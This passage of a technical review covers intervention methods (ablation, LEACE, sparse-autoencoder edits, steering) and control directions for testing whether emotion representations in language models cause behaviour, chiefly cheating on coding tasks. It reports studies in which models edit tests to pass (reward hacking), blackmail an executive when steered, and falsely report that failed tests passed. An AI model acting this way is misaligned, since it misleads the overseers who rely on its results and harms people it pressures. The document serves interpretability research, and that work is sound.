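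The directions must be perpendicular because removing overlapping vectors one after another can restore a component that was already removed. For example, removing $(1, 0)$ from $(4, 3)$ leaves $(0, 3)$. Removing $(0.6, 0.8)$ next gives $(-1.44, 1.08)$, which has a nonzero reading along the first direction again. Subspace ablation would give $(0, 0)$, because the two vectors span the whole two-dimensional space. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but ablating each added direction still removes some unrelated information, so the experiment needs a separate control for the size of the change.

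Removing even a large subspace can leave emotional content behind. Sofroniew and colleagues' deflection vectors respond when a speaker hides or denies an emotion. When they removed from these vectors the components that explain 99% of the variance among the story-based emotion vectors, the deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length. Removing every story-based vector from the model would leave most of the deflection content intact, along with most of the model's separate representation of the other speaker's emotion.

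### Concept erasure and sparse autoencoder features

Concept erasure methods use labeled examples to find which directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to distinguish, for example, desperate stories from other stories by their activations. It removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until classification falls to chance. The removed directions form a subspace, which the experimenter can ablate with the formula above. This can take many rounds and remove far more than the concept.

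Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) instead calculates the smallest average change after which no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activation. For a concept that is either present or absent, the change is

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h_{\text{all}})}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, $\bar h_{\text{all}}$ is the mean over all examples, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the components of the activations vary together. The fraction estimates how much of the concept an activation contains, taking that variation into account. If activations varied equally in every direction, the formula would reduce to mean ablation along $\delta$.

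The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data the experimenter used to calculate the change. Later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and might still recover the concept. A change calculated on stories also may not erase desperation from the model's activations on coding transcripts.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open models. They describe one of their interventions as LEACE-style removal. They collected the pain vectors from a band of layers and removed their main components from the model. This is subspace ablation without the covariance correction, so it does not carry LEACE's guarantee.

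Sparse autoencoders offer another way to choose what to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation $h$ that the network fails to reconstruct. To change the feature's strength to $c$, the experimenter computes $h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$. Setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off. Adding the change to the original activation keeps $\varepsilon$. Passing on only the reconstruction would drop $\varepsilon$, which would alter the run even if no feature were edited.

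Switching off a feature tests whether a behavior depends on it, but the feature's label may not describe what it tracks. Tagliabue and colleagues compared painful sentences with several kinds of non-painful ones in three models and kept the 110 features that responded most consistently, but none reliably tracked pain. Of seven features labeled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one activated at all, in one or two of 15 comparisons. Yet all three models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain". Switching off a feature chosen by its label would have tested very little here.

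### Which layers

A change at one layer can wear off, because every later layer adds its own output to the stream and may write the direction back. Experimenters can repeat the ablation at every layer, or build it into the model. For the second option they replace each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W.$$

No part of the model can then write along $v$. Tagliabue and colleagues did this for the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the outputs of the feedforward blocks, and measured a reading of zero at every layer during generation. When they instead removed a different direction at each layer, the reading fell by only about 40%, because removing one layer's direction leaves part of another's. They put less trust in null results from the weaker interventions. Measuring the reading after an ablation takes little effort, and without that check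 a null result could mean that the ablation failed.

Editing the weights affects every prompt and token. It always sets the reading to zero, so it cannot give the reading the value it would have had without failure.

Adding the same steering vector at ten layers adds roughly ten times as much to the residual stream as adding it at one, before counting how the layers respond to it. Jeong steers at all layers and Khan and colleagues at one, so their steering strengths are not comparable. Moving an intervention to a different layer also changes its effective strength. Tagliabue and colleagues tuned the strength for their 72-billion-parameter model at layer 60 but ran the main experiment at layer 46, which they list as a limitation.

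The layer where emotions are easiest to tell apart is a natural choice for the intervention, but the model does not necessarily use the emotion representation there. In the small model SmolLM2-1.7B, Jeong found that the vectors for 20 emotions were almost identical a quarter of the way through, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The similarity fell to 0.36 halfway through, then rose to 0.41 at three-quarters and 0.93 at the end. In the base Gemma model that Hollowell studied, most of the geometry of the emotion vectors was already present before any layer had run. The layers themselves built up only the differences in arousal, or emotional intensity.

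Sofroniew and colleagues compared correlation with steering by having the model choose between pairs of activities, such as writing poetry and formatting tables. Readings along the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlated with its preferences to about the same degree at every layer they tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Correlation alone would not have distinguished these from the late layers, where steering had little effect.

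For the coding task, the experimenter should therefore try several layers and choose one using tasks that are excluded from the final result. Otherwise, chance will make the best layer look better than it is. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by picking the layer that best distinguished emotions in two datasets, without looking at the sentiment labels they later used to measure the effect. This prevents a biased choice, but the behavior may not depend on the direction at the chosen layer. In very early layers, emotion directions reflect the tone of individual words, so ablating them may change how the model reads the failure messages as well as how it responds to them.

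### Which tokens, and how attention recalls the emotion

The choice of which tokens to edit determines which part of the process the experiment tests. In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only on the words describing half of the activities, so any change in preference had to come from how the model processed those descriptions. Khan and colleagues edited only the text to be classified and left the instructions alone. In the blackmail experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the evaluation.

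In the coding task, changing the signal only in the prompt tests whether its presence at the failure messages affects what follows. Changing it only in the response tests whether it matters while the model reasons and writes code. Changing it in both is the broadest test, but it cannot show when the signal matters. The narrower tests have a weakness that comes from the attention mechanism.

At every layer, the model computes a key and a value from each token's activation and stores them. Attention at later tokens uses the keys to select which values to copy information from. If an experimenter ablates the "desperate" direction at layer 20, but only on newly written tokens, attention at layer 21 can still read the unchanged activations of the failure messages and write the emotion back into the new tokens. The ablation may then remove the emotion for only one layer, so if the model still cheats,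 desperation may still be the reason.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieves information about emotions from earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions and are each mentioned again later. At a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. In another test, a user says a marriage has been either "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" readings on those words still differed in late layers, especially at the colon before the reply. Attention is the only part of the model that can carry this information between tokens.

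To keep the emotion from returning in this way, the experimenter can ablate the direction at every token and at every layer from the chosen one onward. The model can still infer from the failure messages that the situation is desperate, but it can represent this only along some other direction. Ablating only at response tokens leaves recall possible, so finding no effect is weak evidence against a causal role. A reduction in cheating is more informative because it occurs despite any recall.

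Activations stored during steering also remain after the steering stops. Tagliabue and colleagues let models press buttons that reduced or removed the pain vector, but a press affected only new tokens. The stored activations for earlier tokens stayed steered, which makes the models' failure to seek relief hard to interpret. The same problem arises in a second coding attempt if the experimenter steers only during the first. Reprocessing the entire transcript without steering replaces the stored activations, but the text written under steering remains.

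### What the baseline removes

An emotion vector is a difference between two averages, so whatever they share cancels out. Subtracting the mean of all emotions removes everything that emotional texts have in common, including any signal of emotion in general (what psychologists call affect).

In the two-number model, the first number distinguishes desperation from calm and the second represents affect in general. In this invented example, desperate stories average $(3.5, 4)$, calm stories $(-0.5, 4)$ and neutral stories $(1.5, 1)$.

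| Baseline | "Desperate" vector | "Calm" vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two emotions, (1.5, 4) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 |
| Neutral stories, (1.5, 1) | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | 0.38 |

With the first baseline, both vectors are horizontal, so removing them would leave all of the affect in the activation $(4, 3)$. The same would be true with 171 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean across emotions, so removing their vectors can test whether cheating depends on differences between emotions, but not whether it depends on affect in general. The second baseline keeps the part that emotions share, so removing the subspace its vectors span would also remove affect.

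Jeong's results look like the second row. He subtracts activations on neutral text, and even the directions for opposite emotions such as happy and sad had a positive similarity (0.32 in SmolLM2). The shared part may not be affect, because it includes anything else that distinguishes his emotional texts from his neutral ones, and activations in these models tend to point in similar directions anyway. A fair test would need neutral stories that match the emotional ones in genre, length and topic.

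The extra cleaning step, which removes the main components of neutral text, can also change a direction substantially. Khan and colleagues built a direction from negative to positive emotions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without this step. In tweets, cleaning raised its cosine similarity with a direction for positive sentiment from 0.17 to 0.66. They also steered with each version at 5% of each token's activation length and measured how far the model's score for the answer "positive" moved relative to "negative". The original direction moved it by 0.28, less than the largest effect of 50 random directions (0.59), while the cleaned direction moved it by 1.21.

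Comparisons between emotions require the same baseline for each. Tagliabue and colleagues contrast pain with the average of several controls, including fear and negative emotion, so their pain vector largely excludes general unpleasantness. They contrast fear and sadness with neutral text alone, so those vectors may include general unpleasantness. If steering along "pain" and "fear" has different effects, the different baselines could be part of the reason.

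### Choosing an intervention

For the coding task, the question determines both the intervention and where to apply it.

| Research question | Intervention | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stronger "desperate" signal increase cheating? | Positive steering at several strengths | Layers chosen on separate tasks |
| Would the signal that failure produces cause cheating without failure? | Patching the failure value along the direction | Matching tokens of the transcript without repeated failure |
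| How much cheating after failure depends on the raised signal? | Patching the no-failure value along the direction | Matching tokens of the transcript with repeated failure, from the chosen layer onward |
| Does cheating require an unusual reading? | Mean ablation, using ordinary coding transcripts | All tokens, from the chosen layer onward |
| Does cheating survive if the model cannot write along the direction? | Zero ablation through the weights | The whole model |
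| Does failure still matter when the signal cannot vary? | Clamping both transcripts at the same value | All tokens, including new ones |
| Does cheating depend on any of several related emotions? | Subspace ablation | All tokens, from the chosen layer onward |
| Does it depend on affect in general? | Subspace ablation with vectors built against matched neutral text | All tokens, from the chosen layer onward |
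| Does it depend on anything a linear classifier could read as desperation? | INLP or LEACE, fitted on coding transcripts | Each layer from the chosen one onward |
| Does it depend on one learned feature? | Editing a sparse autoencoder feature, after checking what activates it | The layer on which the autoencoder was trained |
| Does any information at a given point carry the effect of failure? | Patching the whole activation | One layer and token at a time |

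## Choosing controls that show the effect is specific to emotion

Subtracting the "desperate" direction might reduce cheating for reasons other than reduced desperation. Any change of the same size might disrupt the model enough to keep it from finding the shortcut, or the direction might include urgency that matters more than the emotion. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter repeats the intervention with other directions, called controls, and compares the results. The table lists the main controls from weakest to strongest.

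| Control direction | Explanation ruled out if "desperate" has a clearly larger effect |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any change of this size would do the same |
| Random direction that follows the model's own activation pattern | Any change along directions in which activations commonly vary would do the same |
| Direction from the same texts with shuffled labels | The texts and the averaging procedure produce the effect, whatever the labels |
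| Matched non-emotional concept, such as urgency | That concept accounts for the effect |
| Another emotion of the same valence (pleasantness) or arousal (intensity) | Any unpleasant or intense emotion would do the same |

Using another emotion as the control is the strictest test of whether an effect is specific to desperation. If "afraid" increased cheating as much as "desperate", the effect would still be emotional, but not specific to desperation. The main test of whether the effect is specific to emotion is the comparison with a matched non-emotional concept.

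### Random directions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses, which makes it a weak control. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The cosine similarity of 320 random directions with the sycophancy direction had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The random directions still produced 26.5% of the sycophancy direction's effect on average. Without controls, researchers would have attributed that share to the concept.

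A specificity test needs more than one or two random directions, because a random direction can change the behavior as much as the direction being tested. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) steered three models along "task badness", a direction they built from stories about tasks going badly. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to solve a programming problem with access to a forbidden function that gave the answer. It cheated in 37 of 198 unsteered runs (19%) and in 6 of 150 (4%) with task badness subtracted. One random direction left the rate at 19%, but another cut it to 1 of 146 runs. With the second random direction, the model wrote three times as much and solved the problem honestly in 60% of runs. The task badness result failed the specificity rule that the team had set in advance.

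An experimenter can instead draw many random directions and count those whose effect is at least as large as that of the emotion direction. If $k$ out of $B$ controls reach it, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 50 controls, the p-value can be no lower than 1/51, or about 0.02, even if no control has an effect close to that of the emotion direction. With the two control directions in the GPT-OSS experiment, it could be no lower than 1/3. Pooling the runs from both directions gives a p-value of 0.021, but that calculation doesn't account for how much the two directions differed. Using several kinds of control raises the minimum. Luo and colleagues used three kinds and a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so 100 controls of each kind could give no less than 3/101, or about 0.03. To test at the 0.01 level, they used 320 of each.

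Two directions of equal length can also disrupt a model to different degrees. Luo and colleagues matched their controls on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, here on unrelated prompts. For a small change of size $c$ along a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. A direction with little influence on the output needs a larger $c$ to cause the same disruption. The experimenter sets $c$ using only the unrelated prompts, so the behavior under study cannot influence the dose.

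*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) matched random directions both ways for four open models and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. On average, the real directions moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points, while the random directions moved it by close to zero with either kind of matching.

Emotion directions have a much larger effect than random ones when the outcome is an emotion label. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering with emotion directions raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by about 5, while random directions of equal length changed it by at most 0.31. An emotion-specific effect is harder to show for cheating, because many changes unrelated to emotion could also affect it.

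### Random directions that resemble real activations

Activations vary far more along some directions than others. A random direction chosen without regard to this pattern can be too weak a control or do unusual damage by moving the activation outside its normal range. To avoid this, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information, uses directions from other features of the same sparse autoencoder as controls. It keeps the position and size of every change and replaces only the direction.

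Another option is to draw random directions with the same covariance as real activations, or to combine the top eight principal components at random, as Luo and colleagues did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses the difference between two real activations, neither of which is the current one. It points out that moving the current activation toward another real one also subtracts part of the current activation, which makes the comparison unfair.

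These controls need their own dose matching. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured each change relative to how much activations naturally vary along its direction. One control had to be almost four times as long as the task badness change to match it on this measure. They also gave the model coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Subtracting task badness cut cheating from 42% to 20%, while a control with the same natural variation made no significant difference.

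### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the concept but keeps the texts and the averaging procedure the same. If the texts come in contrasting pairs, the experimenter randomly chooses which text in each pair to subtract from the other. The concept often remains in the average of these differences.

Suppose four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). Reversing the first pair changes the average to (1.5, −0.5), which is about half as long but has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original. If the experimenter uses this new average as a control and rescales it to the original length, the control is nearly the same intervention as the original.

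Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of these similarities is approximately

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the average difference scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square. $A$ is large when the individual differences lie mostly along the average one, and adding more pairs does not reduce it. In their sycophancy data $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58.

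| Control (320 of each) | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real direction (effect 4.23) | Controls with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real direction failed the shuffled-label test because its corrected p-value was 0.016, and the test required less than 0.01. But all four controls that beat it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it. Without knowing those similarities, a reader might conclude that the concept was unrelated to the effect.

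Raj's shuffled directions averaged close to zero, which doesn't contradict this. About half of such directions point toward the real one and half away from it, so large individual effects can cancel, which makes the spread of the controls as important as their average.

The emotion stories in the coding example don't come in pairs, so the experimenter would shuffle the emotion labels among all the stories. The resulting direction is roughly a random one with the covariance of the stories, so it is only a slightly stronger control than a random direction with the covariance of general text.

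### Matching the size of an ablation

Ablating one direction can change an activation more than ablating another, because the activation may have a larger component along the first. Energy matching corrects for this by making the squared length of the change the same for both.

In the earlier two-number example, the activation is (4, 3). Removing the "desperate" direction (1, 0) changes it by (−4, 0), which has a squared length of 16. Removing a control direction (0, 1) changes it by (0, −3), which has a squared length of 9. To make the two changes the same size, the experimenter multiplies the first by $\beta$, where $16\beta^2 = 9$, so $\beta = 0.75$. The activation then becomes (1, 3) instead of the (0, 3) that full removal would give.

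Khan and colleagues applied this method to seven-dimensional subspaces in two small Qwen models. Removing the whole emotion subspace changed 4.7% of the activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension changed only 0.8% and 0.4%. They therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each text until it changed the same share of the squared length as the random removal.

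Removing emotion still hurt tweet classification more than random removal did. However, the energies imply an average $\beta$ of only about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so most of the emotion component remained. Matching makes the comparison fair, but it no longer tests what happens without the emotion component. To keep the full ablation, an experimenter could look for control subspaces that contain as much energy as the emotion subspace, such as subspaces drawn from the model's activation pattern.

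### Building a matched control direction

Sofroniew and colleagues write that similar methods could extract many other kinds of concept, and they do not suggest that the model represents emotions more strongly than those. They also do not separate emotions cleanly from other human attributes. They give fatigue as an example of an attribute other than emotion, but their list of 171 emotion words includes "tired". The list also includes "alert" and "stuck", though a person can be stuck on a crossword without feeling much emotion.

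A matched control direction should differ from the emotion direction only in its concept. For urgency, an experimenter could build one in six steps.

1. Generate stories with the same template, topics and sample size as for "desperate", which means 1,200 stories in the original recipe. The prompt bans the word "urgent", its synonyms and any emotional content.
2. Average over the same tokens, remove the same neutral components and subtract an equivalent baseline. The "desperate" vector is relative to the mean of many emotions, so "urgent" should be relative to the mean of many non-emotional concepts. Subtracting the emotion mean would make the control point partly away from emotion in general.
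3. Check on held-out stories that both directions identify their concept about equally well. A noisier direction could have a weaker effect for that reason alone.
4. Compare their direct effects on output words by multiplying each direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. A direction that directly promotes "workaround" might increase cheating simply by putting that word in the text.
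5. Apply both at the same layer and tokens, with the same dose.
6. Confirm that the control changes something related to its own concept, such as how urgent the model's writing sounds.

The output words that an emotion direction promotes can show whether it overlaps with other concepts before any steering. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words that the "desperate" direction promotes most include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". In Qwen3.6-27B, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the task-badness direction promotes words about attempts and inability, while the desperation direction promotes words for despair, panic and helplessness.

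A single matched concept gives no distribution to compare against. Since each new direction needs only another set of stories, an experimenter could build directions for 50 non-emotional concepts and use them in the p-value formula in place of random directions.

### Urgency, time pressure, persistence and difficulty

Four non-emotional concepts could plausibly explain the cheating that researchers attribute to desperation. The example stories below are invented.

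| Concept | How it could lead to cheating | A story with the concept but without desperation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The model favors whatever works soonest | A pharmacist calmly fills an emergency order |
| Time pressure | The model links a deadline with cutting corners | A baker has forty minutes of work left and forty minutes until opening |
| Persistence | The model keeps looking after honest methods fail | A birdwatcher returns to the same marsh for a tenth morning |
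| Task difficulty | The model recognizes that ordinary solutions won't work | A watchmaker slowly repairs an intricate movement |

Time pressure needs particular care in the coding task because the tests limit how long the code may run, not how long the model may work, and people use many of the same words to describe both limits.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested controls for difficulty. They asked the model for stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or tracing a memory leak, in the matter-of-fact tone of a careful log with no emotional content. Besides tasks going well or badly, the stories covered tasks that were hard but progressing. The researchers then subtracted several directions at the same layer and strength while Qwen3.6-27B worked on a coding task with contradictory tests.

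| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About the same |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction lowered cheating by 14 points, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection to the task. Subtracting either of the two difficulty directions lowered it only slightly more, so their effect may be close to what many meaningful directions would produce. Subtracting desperation lowered cheating by 33 points, which difficulty alone does not explain.

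Task badness had a much larger effect still, even though its stories contained no overt emotion. In Gemma, subtracting task badness also lowered cheating more than subtracting desperation did (to 20%, compared with 28%). On a second task in Qwen, however, adding the two directions had similar effects, with cheating rising from 41% to 87% for task badness and to 83% for desperation.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that could explain why task badness has the larger effect. The model might represent the kind of situation it is in, such as running out of options, and then continue as texts about that situation usually do. Emotion directions would partly capture this representation because desperate characters tend to be in such situations. Steering toward calm might then change the response's tone without changing what the model does.

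Directions built from examples of cheating are less useful for testing this hypothesis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) steers along a direction that separates text in which a model cheats from text in which it declines to. This can show whether steering changes the behavior, but not whether desperation or urgency leads to cheating, because the direction is defined by cheating.

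### The objection that these are parts of desperation

A desperate person needs something badly, has little time and has run out of good options. Without the urgency and the lack of options, perhaps only general distress remains. Controlling for urgency would then remove part of the desperation whose effect the experiment is meant to test.

This is a good reason not to remove urgency from the "desperate" direction and treat what is left as the emotion. It is a weaker objection to steering with urgency separately, which leaves the "desperate" direction intact. If steering with calm urgency increases cheating as much as steering with "desperate" does, the effect does not require distress.

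An experimenter can also test urgency and distress together by writing four sets of stories, with urgency alone, distress alone, both and neither. They would then build a direction for each of the first three sets relative to the stories with neither. In an invented example, 30% of unsteered runs end in cheating, and steering raises this to 40% with urgency alone, 35% with distress alone and 60% with both. The combined direction adds 30 points, while the separate effects add up to only 15, so urgency and distress interact. If all three directions have the same length, a larger dose would not explain the difference, because each part is weaker in the combined direction than on its own.

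Persistence raises a different problem because it may be a result of desperation. With a moderate amount of task badness subtracted, Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs that ended in cheating, the model first edited the tests at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. If desperation leads to cheating by making the model give up on honest attempts sooner, persistence is a later mediator on the same path. Holding it fixed would remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

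### What orthogonalizing discards

Orthogonalizing removes from one direction whatever lies along another. For "desperate" and "urgent" directions of length one, the remainder is

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v_{\text{desp}} - (v_{\text{desp}} \cdot v_{\text{urg}})\,v_{\text{urg}}.$$

If their cosine similarity were 0.95, the remainder would have a length of only 0.31. Rescaling it to length one would multiply everything in it by more than three, including errors from the finite sample of stories.

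The formula assigns everything the two concepts share to urgency. If the remainder still increases cheating, "desperate" contains something relevant that this urgency direction does not. If the remainder has no effect, the shared part may have caused the increase, and that part could belong to desperation as much as to urgency. It therefore helps to orthogonalize urgency against "desperate" as well. If both original directions increase cheating but neither remainder does, the effect comes from what they share, and we can't tell from the geometry alone what to call it.

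Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used this method to split the task-badness direction into a "mood" part, which lies in the space spanned by 53 emotion directions, and a "task" part at right angles to all of them. The mood part made up 34% of the squared length, compared with about 1% expected for a random direction in a 5,000-dimensional space. The story prompt had banned emotion, so banning emotional content is not enough to make a control non-emotional.

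They then rescaled both parts to equal length and subtracted each separately. Subtracting the mood part lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, and subtracting the task part lowered it to 70%. This is evidence against a purely situational explanation, although rescaling made the mood part about 70% larger than it was in the original direction. The label "mood" is also uncertain, because one of the emotions this part most resembled was "overwhelmed", and stories about overwhelmed people also describe situations with too much to do.

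Orthogonalizing against a single urgency direction may also leave some urgency behind, because urgency, like refusal, could depend on several directions. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies steering vectors that, as a side effect, make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction from these vectors reduced the side effect only slightly, because several independent directions contribute to refusal.

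The similarity between two behaviors' directions doesn't reliably predict how much steering one will affect the other. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found only a modest correlation (0.29) between similarity and effect. When Raj compared absolute values, the correlation was 0.04.

### Other emotions of the same valence or arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that emotion vectors lie roughly in a circle on a plane whose axes are valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The "desperate" vector may therefore affect cheating only because desperation is unpleasant and intense. A "terrified" vector would be a control that shares both properties, while "gloomy" would be less intense and "ecstatic" would be pleasant. If "terrified" increases cheating as much as "desperate" does, but "gloomy" and "ecstatic" do not increase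 it, unpleasant arousal explains the results better than desperation does.

A related emotion may have a large effect just because its direction overlaps with the one under study. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, control directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 produced 85%. These figures come from one behavior in one model, but they are a reason to report each emotion's similarity to "desperate" alongside its effect.

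Some emotions may be too similar to serve as controls for each other. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports this for the high-arousal emotions in a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The directions for two of these emotions were almost as similar to each other as a single emotion's direction was across speakers. Orthogonalizing them to remove their shared component left a direction with no steering effect, while keeping half of that component restored control over one of the emotions, so the shared component was necessary for the effect. For text, an experimenter can run the same check by computing the "desperate" direction twice, from separate halves of the stories. If the two versions are no more similar to each other than to "terrified", comparing these emotions will show little about whether an effect is specific to one of them.

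### Why a control has to work on its own concept

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used the same protocol to extract emotion vectors and a non-emotional vector. The non-emotional vector represents the contrast between deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by their outcomes. The study tested whether steering changed models' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that shows voters which parties they agree with.

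In Mistral-7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right, although the ranking of parties held steady in all 84 steered conditions. The moral-reasoning vector shifted the model's moral judgments as predicted (p = 0.011) but did not change its answers on either of two political tests. This makes it a useful control, because it shows that a vector from this protocol can affect its own concept without also shifting political answers.

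The same comparison is uninformative in Gemma-2-9B, where the moral-reasoning vector had no effect even on moral reasoning. The vector may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer for that model. The political test was also insensitive in Gemma, whose answers were locked on 95% of the questionnaire's statements. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had locked answers on 89%, so steering had little chance to change either model's responses. The coding task has a similar limit. If a model cheats in 97% of runs, steering can barely increase the rate, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added their directions on a task with a 41% rate instead.

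### Off-target measures

Intervening on an emotion direction can reduce cheating more than any control does, but still do so by damaging something else in the model. Experimenters therefore also measure the intervention's effects on unrelated behaviors, fluency and general ability.

Luo and colleagues tested steering against sycophancy on pairs of prompts about 64 facts, with the user wrong in one prompt and right in the other. When the user was wrong, steering made both models they tested favor the correct answer more, by both scoring methods. But in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also made the model favor the correct answer less when the user was right. The steering had made the models contradict users in general, which would have looked like success if the test had included only mistaken users.

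Standard ability tests can miss the relevant damage. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the amount of task badness they subtracted, Qwen stopped cheating entirely. Its scores fell by 5.8 points on a test of grade-school math and 3.7 points on one of broader knowledge. But in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a failure message, so it no longer had a reason to cheat. It still solved a solvable version of the task in all 20 runs, because its belief that the tests had passed was correct there. Off-target measures for this behavior therefore have to include a task that depends on noticing failure.

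Setting a limit in advance on the damage to a model's abilities prevents experimenters from choosing a steering strength only by its effect on the target behavior. Raj selected the strongest steering whose estimated loss on three ability tests stayed within a fixed limit, allowing for sampling error, and then checked it on new questions. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 interventions still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. The limit protected abilities outside those tests less well. Accuracy on math problems fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 results clearly showed a drop. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%.

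Steering can also stop a model from finishing its answer. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen with task badness beyond the range they considered safe, between 4% and 13% of its responses ran past the time limit, and about 20% did at an even higher strength. An unfinished run may contain no cheating, so experimenters should count unfinished runs separately from honest ones.

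## What adding emotion directions has shown

Sofroniew and colleagues found in four kinds of test that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion directions changed which activities it preferred, how often it blackmailed an executive, how often it cheated on coding tasks, and how readily it went along with users' implausible beliefs. The paper and its appendices don't describe steering with a random direction or a non-emotional concept as a control for any of these effects. The evidence on whether the effects are specific to the emotion steered therefore comes from comparing emotions, varying the steering strength and reading the steered transcripts.

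### Preferences between activities

The team wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful and engaging to unsafe. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they had the model choose between the two activities, labeled A and B, and compared the scores it gave to the tokens "A" and "B". They turned the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one side beats the other from the gap between their ratings. Being trusted with something important to someone had a rating of 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

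An activity's rating correlated with the emotion readings on its description, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test whether the emotion directions influence the model's choices, the researchers picked 35 of them, some with positive correlations and some with negative. They added each one to the model's activations on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the average rating of the steered activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of its match-ups, and one with a 303-point deficit wins about 15%. Across the 35 directions, the steering effects closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85).

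Many emotion directions differ mainly in valence, so the 35 tests are not independent. The more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more positively its reading correlates with preference (r = 0.76). A single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could therefore produce much of the 0.85 correlation. The experiment is better evidence that valence shifts preferences than that specific emotions such as bliss or hostility have their own effects.

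The steering strength was also large, at 0.5 times the average length of the residual stream vector, compared with at most 0.1 in the blackmail and coding tests. To see how steering affected the model's understanding, the team asked it to describe activities while steering on the description. With "blissful" at 0.3, the model still recognized a fraudulent activity as fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the shift in preferences at 0.5 may therefore come from the model no longer recognizing what the option was.

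### Blackmail

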